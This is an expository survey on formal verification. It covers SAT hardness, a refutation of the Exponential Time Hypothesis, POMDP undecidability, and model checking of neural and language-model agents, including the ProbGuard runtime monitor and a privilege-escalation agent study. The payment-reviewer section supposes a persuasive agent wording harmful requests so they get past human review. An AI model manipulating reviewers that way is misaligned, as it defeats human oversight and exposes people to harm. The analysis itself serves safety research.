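Eleven pigeons do not fit into ten holes if each hole holds only one pigeon. A SAT formula can encode this problem with a variable for each pair of pigeon and hole, clauses that put every pigeon in some hole, and clauses that forbid two pigeons in the same hole. For 21 pigeons and 20 holes, the formula has 420 variables and 4,221 clauses, which is tiny by industrial standards.

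Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs for these formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. A solver that relies only on resolution therefore has to rule out an enormous number of arrangements, whatever guesses it makes, even though simple counting gives the answer.

Other kinds of reasoning remove the difficulty. The pigeons are interchangeable, so a program that detects this symmetry can check one arrangement and skip those that differ only in which pigeon is which. The sequential winner in 2026 combined a standard solver with Satsuma, a tool that exploits such symmetries.

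Pigeonhole formulas resemble the small POMDPs that current tools cannot solve, because in both cases size is a poor guide to difficulty. But Haken's theorem limits only one method of proof, and a different method avoids that limit, whereas the undecidability theorem applies to every algorithm.

### A refuted conjecture and a proved theorem

Until October 2026, many researchers also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has three alternatives, needs time 2ᶜⁿ on formulas with *n* variables.

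OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, together with a version that the proof checker Lean verified. As Lance Fortnow explains on his blog in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm solves formulas with *n* variables and *m* clauses in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

The exponent still grows with *n*, but more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. The algorithm also counts solutions and works for clauses of any fixed length. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of that refutation on October 16 without human input.

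The result does not settle whether P equals NP, and SAT remains NP-complete. It also does not speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow notes that it does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT introduces too many variables. But the many theorems in complexity theory of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard" no longer show that the problems are hard, although they may be hard for other reasons.

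The refutation has not yet changed practical solving. If the hidden constant in the exponent is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is about 0.97*n* for a million variables and drops below *n*/2 only beyond 2²⁵⁶ variables. The actual algorithm is even further from practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat clause learning.

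SAT solvers already worked well when most experts believed the hypothesis, and they have not improved since it was found to be false. This supports the optimists' claim that worst-case results are a poor guide to how hard everyday instances are.

The hypothesis was an unproved conjecture, and it was refuted when someone found an algorithm it had ruled out. This is no reason to expect that the limits on POMDPs will also be overturned, because the undecidability of the threshold problem is a proved theorem that no future algorithm can refute.

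Some of the other hardness results for POMDPs depend on unproved assumptions. NP-complete problems need more than polynomial time only if P ≠ NP, and PSPACE-complete problems only if P ≠ PSPACE. EXPTIME-complete problems, however, have been proved to need more than polynomial time. One of them is deciding whether a target can be reached with probability exactly 1, so that problem will stay hard in the worst case even if P turns out to equal NP.

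### Where SAT and POMDPs differ

A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ assignments, and a circuit with *n* memory bits has at most 2ⁿ states. These numbers can be enormous, but they are finite, so a correct solver with enough time and memory always finishes. If it times out, more time and memory would have produced an answer. A POMDP tool may be searching through infinitely many beliefs or ever larger controllers, so if it times out, it might never have finished even with unlimited time and memory.

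The comparison is fairer for deterministic controllers with a fixed amount of memory, because finding a good one is NP-complete, like SAT. SMPMC even uses a constraint solver to learn from failed choices. The success of SAT solvers therefore makes it reasonable to expect progress in finding such controllers, but not in proving that no controller of any size does better.

That second task needs a certificate for a negative answer. In SAT, such a certificate always exists, although it may be exponentially long. A safe circuit always has an inductive invariant too, since the set of reachable states is one. For a POMDP, a similar certificate would be a function U that assigns a number to every belief. Suppose that U is 1 at the target, never negative, and satisfies

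U(b) ≥ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) · U(b′)

for every belief *b* and action *a*, where b′ is the belief after action *a* and observation *o*. Then no step can raise the expected value of U, whichever action the agent picks, so no policy reaches the target with probability above U at the initial belief. The fully observable bound is the simplest example.

The true value function always satisfies this condition, so mathematically every correct upper bound has a certificate, but the function may have no finite description that a program can check. If it always had one, a program could confirm every true upper bound by trying all descriptions in turn, which the undecidability theorem rules out. A POMDP tool can therefore certify every policy that beats a threshold, but when no policy beats it, the tool can certify this only in some cases.

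Probabilities also make it harder to reuse what a search has found. The learned clause "¬a or ¬d" is exactly true and applies wherever *a* and *d* occur together. A bound on the value of one belief holds unchanged only for that belief, and a run may never return to it. Mixtures extend the bound to nearby beliefs but make it looser. A learned fact may also depend on the threshold. If two choices together make a success probability of 0.9 impossible, they may still allow 0.8, so a search with the lower threshold cannot reuse the conflict.

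Numerical results are also harder to check than SAT proofs, which a checker can verify just by comparing symbols. Probabilistic model checkers often use rounded arithmetic, and a rounding error can change the answer when a value is close to the threshold. Exact fractions avoid this problem but can be much slower.

The fields also differ in how many problems researchers can test on. The hardware competition could draw on over 20,000 problems, and Biere describes a collection of 5,355 formulas from the 2022 SAT competition. Research on POMDPs relies on a few dozen models. A large shared collection lets researchers tell whether a new solver is an improvement. In Biere's comparison on the same 2022 benchmarks, for instance, a winning solver from 2016 solved 237 problems and one from 2021 solved 284. A large collection also allows experiments like that of Zhang and colleagues, which would be hard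 to repeat with a handful of robot grids.

This difference could disappear if engineers published more POMDPs from real projects, but the infinite search space, the missing certificates and the probabilities are inherent to the problem.

### Program termination, a closer precedent

Tools that prove that programs stop are a better comparison. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so termination provers face the same kind of barrier as POMDP tools. In the annual competition, a prover returns YES or NO with a proof, or MAYBE if it cannot decide. Termination Portal's *Termination Competition 2025* (2025) sets a limit of 60 seconds per problem.

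To prove that a loop stops, a prover usually looks for a quantity that falls by at least 1 in every round and cannot fall below zero. Consider a loop that runs while *x* is positive. Each round either lowers *x* by 1 and raises *y* by 5 or, if *y* is positive, lowers *y* by 1 and leaves *x* unchanged. Neither *x* nor *y* falls in every round, but 6*x* + *y* always falls by 1, so the loop stops if *y* starts at zero or above.

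To prove that a loop can run forever, the prover looks for a condition that stays true and keeps the loop running. For example, if a loop adds 1 to *x* while *x* is positive, and *x* starts positive, then *x* stays positive and the loop never ends. The values of *x* never repeat, so checking whether the program returns to an earlier state would not detect the infinite loop.

Both methods resemble the search for an inductive invariant or for the function U. The prover tries expressions of a certain form, such as sums of variables with whole-number weights, and checks a condition on single steps. If it finds a suitable expression, the proof covers runs of any length. If not, the program may still stop for a reason that no expression of that form captures.

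Deciding whether a program stops on every input is in one respect harder than the threshold problem for POMDPs. The threshold problem is semi-decidable, whereas no procedure can confirm all the "yes" cases of termination or all the "no" cases. Termination provers still settle many examples of both kinds.

*termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026) reports results from 13 competition categories. The largest advance was in string rewriting, where a program repeatedly replaces one piece of text with another. The prover MnM solved 131 problems that no tool had solved in earlier competitions, and three other tools added 16 new proofs. These problems apparently all came from one researcher's submission in 2025, so the advance may not extend to other kinds of rewriting. Frohn reports no progress in four of the other categories.

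For programs that calculate with whole numbers, the tool Golem gave 459 more answers than before, 309 YES and 150 NO. But the whole field produced only five new proofs in this category, so Golem's new answers were mostly to problems that other provers could already solve. The problems were just as undecidable as before, so the gain shows how much a prover's success depends on its methods.

Termination provers still have trouble with small, unfamiliar problems. One researcher submitted 16 new string-rewriting examples that were meant to run forever without looping. All the tools proved that one of them terminates, and four tools found a loop in another. AProVE, a long-established prover, gave proofs without checkable certificates for two more. It also gave a faulty proof that one example terminates. The tools solved none of the rest.

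Such errors are a reason to require certificates here too. In the category for whole-number programs, the provers VeryMax and KoAT gave conflicting answers, and the organisers could not resolve the conflict. Undecidability does not justify a wrong YES, since the tool could have answered MAYBE.

Termination provers are also starting to handle probabilistic programs. The competition had demonstration categories for probabilistic rewriting in 2026, and AProVE can now always decide whether programs in certain restricted classes stop with probability 1. Researchers have taken the same approach with revealing POMDPs, restricting the class of models so that some questions become decidable.

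Termination provers show that tools for an undecidable problem can be useful and improve for years. They may have an advantage over POMDP tools, though, because a programmer usually has a reason to believe that a loop will stop, such as a shrinking list or a counter that runs down, and a prover can often find that reason. If the prover returns MAYBE, the programmer can rewrite the loop to make the reason clearer. A robot designer can similarly add a sensor or simplify the controller until the tools find a proof. But someone who has to bound an attacker's probability of success cannot redesign the attacker, and often has no simple reason to expect that the probability is below 0.7 rather than 0.8.

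An unfinished POMDP analysis can still be more useful than a MAYBE. Even when its lower and upper bounds have not met, as with Refuel-08, they settle the question for every threshold outside the gap between them.

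## What this means for learned agents

The undecidability theorem does not apply to a trained agent with fixed weights, because the theorem concerns the search over all policies and such an agent is a single policy. If the agent's memory is finite, it is a finite-state controller, which a model checker can check by solving a finite Markov chain.

The obstacle is the number of possible memory states. A recurrent neural network's memory is a list of numbers that it carries from one step to the next. If the list contains 512 numbers of 16 bits each, it has up to 2⁸¹⁹² possible values, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. The memory of a language-model agent is mainly its context window, the text the model can take into account. A window of 128,000 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. No computer can build the full chain for either agent, so every practical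 method leaves something out, and its guarantee covers only what remains.

### Building only the states an agent reaches

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool of the same name that ignores states the agent never visits. The tool starts at the model's initial state, runs the agent's neural network to get an action, and adds every state that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear, then passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm. Since the tool uses only the network's outputs, the number of layers and weights affects the running time but not the method.

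Gross (2026), in a later paper also titled *COOL-MC*, applied the tool to a network that schedules maintenance for three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), and the three share a budget that refills every four years. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. Under the trained policy, Storm computed a 3.55% probability that at least one bridge fails, using only 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. The whole check took 51 seconds. The lowest possible failure probability in this model is 0, so the trained policy is not optimal.

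The tool can also show how a policy reacts to false inputs. When Gross changed the network's input so that it always indicated the last four years of the plan, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. The network had apparently learned to do less maintenance near the end, since training did not penalize a collapse after year 20.

These numbers are exact for the given model and policy, but the policy includes how the network's output becomes an action. Many networks return a probability for each action, and the user can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) compares the two for a network that plays a climbing game with falling objects. If the network always takes the most likely action, it reaches 8,192 states and never collides with an object. If it samples,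 it reaches 40,960 states, as many as the full model contains, and collides with probability 1. The property sets no time limit, so presumably even a small chance of a bad move is enough for an eventual collision. A safety result for one way of choosing actions therefore does not carry over to the other, even with the same weights.

Sampling also removes much of the saving from building only the reachable states, because a network usually gives every action some positive probability. In the climbing game, the check took 22 minutes with sampling and about two and a half minutes without it. Almost all of this time goes into building the chain, which requires running the network in every state. Storm analysed the full model without the network in 0.4 seconds.

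COOL-MC requires a policy without memory. In principle, one could extend it to recurrent networks by exploring pairs of a model state and a network memory, but a recurrent network usually has a different memory after each history. If every step can produce two different observations, there may be a billion such pairs after 30 steps. This extension could still work for short tasks, or for networks that happen to return to the same few memory values.

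### The same check for language models

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) replaced the network with a language model. Their program describes each state in a written prompt, extracts an action from the reply and expands the chain as before. The language model has no memory of earlier steps, and fixed random seeds ensure it always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

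Five small open models were tested on three tasks. The resulting chains had between 4 and 691 states. On a four-by-four frozen lake, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time, four of the models fell into the water with probability 0.96 or more. A network trained for the task fell in with probability 0.18. In a taxi task, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel. In a stock-trading task, one went bankrupt with probability 0.15, three never did, and the fifth did not finish within five hours. These models are far weaker than the agents that companies use in 2026, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

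The fifth model on the lake, Mistral 7B, had a probability of 0 of falling into the water, the best result of any model. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, the same chain that results from choosing UP in every cell of the top row. The agent slides along the edge forever and never reaches the goal. The model checker's result was correct, but the property did not require the agent to reach the goal.

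Running the language models took most of the time. The slowest, a small reasoning model, needed more than four hours for a chain of 17 states. The certificate covers a specific combination of language model, prompt, seed and the program that extracts the action, so rewording the prompt requires a new check. This kind of exploration also does not extend to an agent that keeps its whole conversation in the context window, because almost every history would be a new state. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) instead models the generated text itself as a Markov chain in PRISM's language.

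### Replacing the network with a controller

If a recurrent network's memory is too large to analyse, one can try to extract a small finite-state controller that behaves similarly. Carr, Jansen and Topcu do this in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) by passing the network's memory through a bottleneck, a small additional network whose units can take only a few values. They developed the approach further in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021). *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives an example with three units that can each be −1, 0 or 1. Each of the 3³ = 27 combinations becomes a memory node, so the controller is small enough to check easily.

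If the controller fails the check, the program either changes the number of memory nodes or trains the network further on the situations that caused the failure. It then extracts a new controller and checks it.

A successful check certifies the controller, and it certifies the original agent only if the controller replaces the network in operation, because the two can behave differently. For example, a network might wait 40 steps before acting while its observation stays the same. A deterministic controller with 27 nodes must repeat a node within that time, so it either acts too early or never acts.

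*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a controller to the network's decisions on sampled runs, so that the two agree as often as possible. Agreement on most steps is weaker evidence than it seems. If the controller and the network differ with probability at most ε at each step on which they have agreed so far, the probability of any event within H steps differs between them by at most

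1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ.

For ε = 0.001, this is about 0.01 over ten steps but 0.63 over 1,000, so a certificate for the controller carries over to the network only for short runs. Also, ε is an estimate from samples.

An extracted controller that passes a model checker has the same kind of certificate as one from PAYNT or CPLUS, and the network serves only as a source of good guesses. The extraction step, however, may never produce a good controller. Chakraborty and colleagues' statement that methods of this type provide no formal guarantees is therefore true of extraction alone, but too harsh on extraction combined with model checking.

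Replacing the network with the controller may reduce performance somewhat. According to the 2026 paper, difficult POMDPs often have small controllers that come close to the optimum, which is consistent with PAYNT's good results on several benchmarks. A small controller is less likely to come close for an agent that has to remember a long conversation.

### Running the agent many times

Sampling avoids the problem of size altogether. One runs the agent *n* times and counts the failures. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed failure rate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

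n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Keeping the error to at most 0.01 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) requires 18,445 runs. The formula has no term that depends on the agent, so the number is the same for a thermostat and a large language model.

Ruling out rarer failures takes more test runs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million requires this chance to be at most 0.05 for p = 10⁻⁶, which takes about 3 million runs without a failure. A test that allows one failure takes about 4.7 million runs. If a run takes one minute, 3 million runs take 5.7 years on one machine.

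Model checking has a clear advantage over sampling when probabilities are very small. In the bridge study, Storm computed that the network exhausts its budget with probability 1.17 × 10⁻⁶, and the whole check took less than a minute. Estimating that probability by sampling would take many millions of simulated runs. But Storm's result is precise only for the model, whereas one can sample the real system without a model.

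The statistical guarantee requires that the runs be independent and that the situations in the test have the same distribution as those in use. An attacker who looks for the agent's weak points violates the second condition, because attacks concentrate on situations that the test may have included rarely or never. Each run must also end, so sampling alone provides little evidence of safety over an unlimited horizon. A run of 1,000 steps without a failure does not rule out a failure at step 1,001. Finally, the guarantee applies only to the agent with the weights it had during the test, because further training produces a new policy that the old runs did not sample.

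### Bounding every agent at once

An upper bound over all policies holds for every agent that acts in the model, however it was trained and however much memory it has, so there is no need to analyse the agent itself. This includes an agent that continues to learn, because its changing behaviour is still a rule that picks actions from the history. The simplest such bound treats the agent as if it saw the full state, and computing it takes polynomial time in the size of the model.

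This bound is often useless because the worst possible agent performs very badly. When Gross and Spieker analysed the full model of a grid world with moving obstacles, the highest probability of a collision within 100 steps was 1. The trained network collided with probability 0.84, but the bound would have been the same for a careful agent.

The bound becomes useful when the surroundings restrict what an agent can do. Suppose that an agent can request at most ten payments, and a human reviewer fails to stop a harmful request with probability 0.001. Whatever the agent does, the probability that a harmful payment goes through is at most

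1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01.

This guarantee holds for every agent in the model, and nobody has to inspect the agent's weights to obtain it. But it assumes that the reviewer's error rate does not depend on how the agent words its requests. If 0.001 is an average over ordinary requests, a persuasive agent may get past the reviewer much more often. With a wording that succeeds 5% of the time, the probability covered by the guarantee rises to 40%.

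### Where the probabilities come from

All the methods above except sampling from the real system need a model with known states and transition probabilities. For a board game or a protocol that tosses coins, these follow from the rules. Volk and colleagues point out that even then the user must keep the number of states finite, since an unbounded counter or list would make the model's construction run forever. For an agent that browses the web or works with people, somebody has to choose the states and estimate or invent the probabilities.

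Gross warns that the transition probabilities and deterioration rates in the bridge model are artificial, so the 3.55% figure is not a prediction for real bridges. Uncertainty in such inputs can easily outweigh the model checker's precision. For example, if each step fails with probability 0.001, a run of 1,000 steps fails with probability 0.63, but this rises to 0.86 if the true probability per step is 0.002.

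One answer is to replace each exact probability with a range. In an interval MDP, the user specifies a lower and an upper limit for every transition. This is a special case of a robust MDP, in which the transition probabilities belong to some set of possibilities. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the analysis as a game. The agent picks an action, and an opponent called nature picks the probabilities from the permitted set that are worst for the agent. If the agent wants to reach a target, the value satisfies

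V(s) = maxₐ minₚ Σₛ′ P(s′) · V(s′),

where P ranges over the distributions permitted for state *s* and action *a*. For a safety proof against an attacker, nature helps the attacker instead, and the minimum becomes a maximum.

With intervals, nature's choice is easy to compute. Suppose that an action can lead to three states with values 1, 0.5 and 0:

| Next state's value | Permitted probability | Worst case | Best case |
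|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average value | | 0.75 | 0.945 |

The worst-case calculation first gives each possible next state its lower limit, which uses up 0.66 of the probability. It then adds as much as possible to the worst state, then to the next worst, until the total is 1. Repeating this calculation in every state gives a guarantee that holds for all probabilities within the intervals. PRISM and Storm both support interval models.

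Choosing the unknown probabilities independently gives a more pessimistic answer, especially when several of them depend on the same unknown quantity. Suppose that a failure requires a sensor to err to the left once and then to the right once. The sensor errs to the left with an unknown probability *q* between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise to the right. The probability of failure is q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. If *q* can differ between the two steps, the worst case is 0.9 the first time and 0.1 the second, and the bound rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Suilen and colleagues call a set of possibilities rectangular if the choices in different states are independent. Rectangular sets allow the simple calculation above. Keeping the dependencies gives a tighter answer, but even evaluating one fixed policy can then become NP-hard.

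Even in simple POMDPs, a controller can visit the same state with different memory nodes, so the same unknown probability appears several times in the product of the POMDP and the controller. Treating the copies as independent gives a safe but pessimistic bound on the controller's performance. A search for a robust controller can alternate between finding the worst probabilities for the current controller and finding a better controller for those probabilities. Whether any other controller does better is undecidable in general, because an ordinary POMDP is a robust POMDP whose probability intervals have width zero.

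Intervals also need data. If a step succeeded in all of 1,000 observations, its true failure rate may still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Over 100 such steps, the probability of at least one failure could be as high as 26%. Intervals also cover only errors in the probabilities of the listed transitions, so they can't account for a state that was left out of the model, such as one in which a user pastes a malicious instruction into the conversation.

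### Chains learned from language-model agents

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 learn a Markov chain from records of an agent's runs instead of using a hand-written model. The chain describes the agent and its surroundings together. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found only one study of probabilistic safety in its collection and none that applies PRISM-style model checking to the plans of language-model agents. The survey also mentions AgentGuard, a system from outside the collection that learns an MDP while the agent is running and repeatedly checks that model.

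*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), the only study in the collection, presents a monitor that describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. Three such facts give at most eight states. The monitor counts how often one state follows another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability is 17%. The monitor also adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that an event missing from the records does not get probability 0.

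While the agent works, PRISM computes the probability that, from its current state, the agent will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Without the monitor, a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 41% of cases and completed 59% of its tasks. With warnings at a threshold of 0.9, it behaved unsafely in 14% of cases and completed 48% of its tasks. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour to 3% of cases but also cut task completion to 10%.

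The monitor is useful, but its probabilities are rough. Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculate that an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for a single property in their driving experiments, and 530 to about 100,000 for a stronger guarantee about the household agents. Hoeffding's inequality also gives 185 for ε = 0.1. The driving experiments used neural networks and hand-written control logic instead of a language model. On safe drives, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but it raised them on 75% of the drives at 0.5 and on all of them at 0.7. Wang and Wei attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to errors in the learned chain.

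*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on 12 deliberately vulnerable computers. The agent used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash to choose commands, and the study recorded 20 runs of at most 20 turns on each computer. A language model then sorted the commands and their outputs into categories, and the Alergia algorithm built a Markov chain from the sorted records. On one computer, the agent in 30% of cases exploited a weakness immediately after discovering it, and otherwise kept exploring. If each run reached that point once, this is six of 20 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%.

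Every path in that part of the chain ends in success, but 20 successes in 20 runs rule out only failure rates above 14%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use their chains to explain the agent's strategy, and rough numbers are good enough for that. They also turned the chains into written advice for a smaller language model. With the most effective kind of advice, the smaller model succeeded in 17 of 60 attempts, up from 3.

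More runs would reduce these errors, but they cannot fix a chain with the wrong states. Suppose an agent always tries a password three times and then gives up, and the records have a single state called "attempt". Two out of three attempts are followed by another one, so the learned chain continues with probability 2/3 each time and reaches a fourth attempt with probability (2/3)³, or about 0.30. If a fourth attempt would lock the account, the model checker will report a 30% risk of a lockout, although this agent never causes one. In other cases the same mistake hides a real risk. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover such errors. Alergia can avoid some of them because it assigns two points in the records to different states if the agent's later behaviour differs clearly between them. With enough runs, it would turn the three attempts into three states.

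*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds tests of model fit to TraceToChain, a program that groups an agent's steps into states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, and fits a Markov chain to them. One test compares the time the agent takes to succeed with the time the chain implies. Another checks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one when the current state is already known. On 15 artificial data sets where the previous state did help, the first test found no mismatch, while the second rejected the chain every time. A chain can therefore match how long an agent takes to succeed and still be wrong about the steps it takes to get there.

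In the main experiment, the program learned Markov chains from half of the runs of seven simulated agents and used them to predict the other half. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than 0.053. But the simulated agents were themselves Markov chains, with transition probabilities derived from published summaries of real agents, so this was a favourable test. The paper leaves runs from real benchmarks to future work.

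The table compares the four studies. The accuracy for 20 and 30 runs is the margin of error for the share of runs with a given outcome, calculated at 95% confidence using Hoeffding's inequality.

| Study | How the chain was built | Size | Property | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | From a hand-written model, with a language model choosing each action | 4 to 691 states | Avoiding water, empty tank or bankruptcy | Exact for the given model |
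| Wang and Wei | Counts over yes-or-no facts | Up to 32 states in timing tests | Staying safe from the current state | ±0.25 for 30 runs |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | Categories chosen by a language model, then Alergia | 20 runs of up to 20 turns per computer | Gaining administrator rights | ±0.30 for 20 runs |
| *Measuring the Unmeasurable* | Automatic grouping of steps, then counts | About six states in the examples | Success within a number of steps | Within 0.053, on simulated agents |

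The only exact results are for an artificial world with known rules. For agents in more realistic environments, a model checker computes an exact answer for an approximate Markov chain, so how far the answer can be trusted depends on how good the approximation is.

### Modelling problems and undecidable ones

These studies suggest that modelling and scale limit the verification of learned agents more than undecidability does. Each checks a fixed policy or a fixed chain, and none failed because a problem was undecidable. The difficulties came earlier, in choosing states, collecting enough runs and keeping the chain small.

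Inspectors' ratings of the same bridge component can differ by several points, and routine inspections often miss internal corrosion, so a POMDP would describe the task better than an MDP. Gross still used an MDP in the bridge study because a POMDP requires data on inspection accuracy, which are rarely available. The difficulty of solving a POMDP did not affect the choice.

The problem becomes undecidable again when the guarantee has to extend beyond a single fixed agent with limited memory. The clearest case is an agent that can write files and run programs without limit. Its memory is unbounded, and checking even this single policy is undecidable, as Franco and Gershenson's construction shows. Limiting storage or running time makes the problem decidable, though not easy.

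An agent that keeps learning is still a single policy with finite memory if its learning rule is fixed and its storage is finite, because its weights are part of that memory. A model checker could analyse it in theory, but seven billion 16-bit weights have 2 to the power of 112 billion possible values, and the weights change with the data the agent encounters. If updates are rare, the developer can repeat the check after each one. Otherwise the guarantee has to cover every policy the agent might learn, and the simplest way to do this is to prove a bound that holds for all policies.

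The same applies to a regulator who wants to approve a setting for agents not yet trained, or to an operator who expects attacks by unknown agents. If these agents see only part of their surroundings, the exact threshold question is the one the theorem proves undecidable. Bounds can still be computed, and the bound for an agent that sees everything takes little computation, but no method can tighten such bounds to the true value in every model.

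How much this matters depends on the model. For an intruder who cannot see the guards, the easily computed bound may be far too high, and the quality of the guarantee then depends on how well the POMDP tools work on that building. In the payment example, an agent that makes ten harmful requests attains the bound without observing anything, so the bound is exact. The only remaining uncertainty is how often the reviewer lets a harmful request through.
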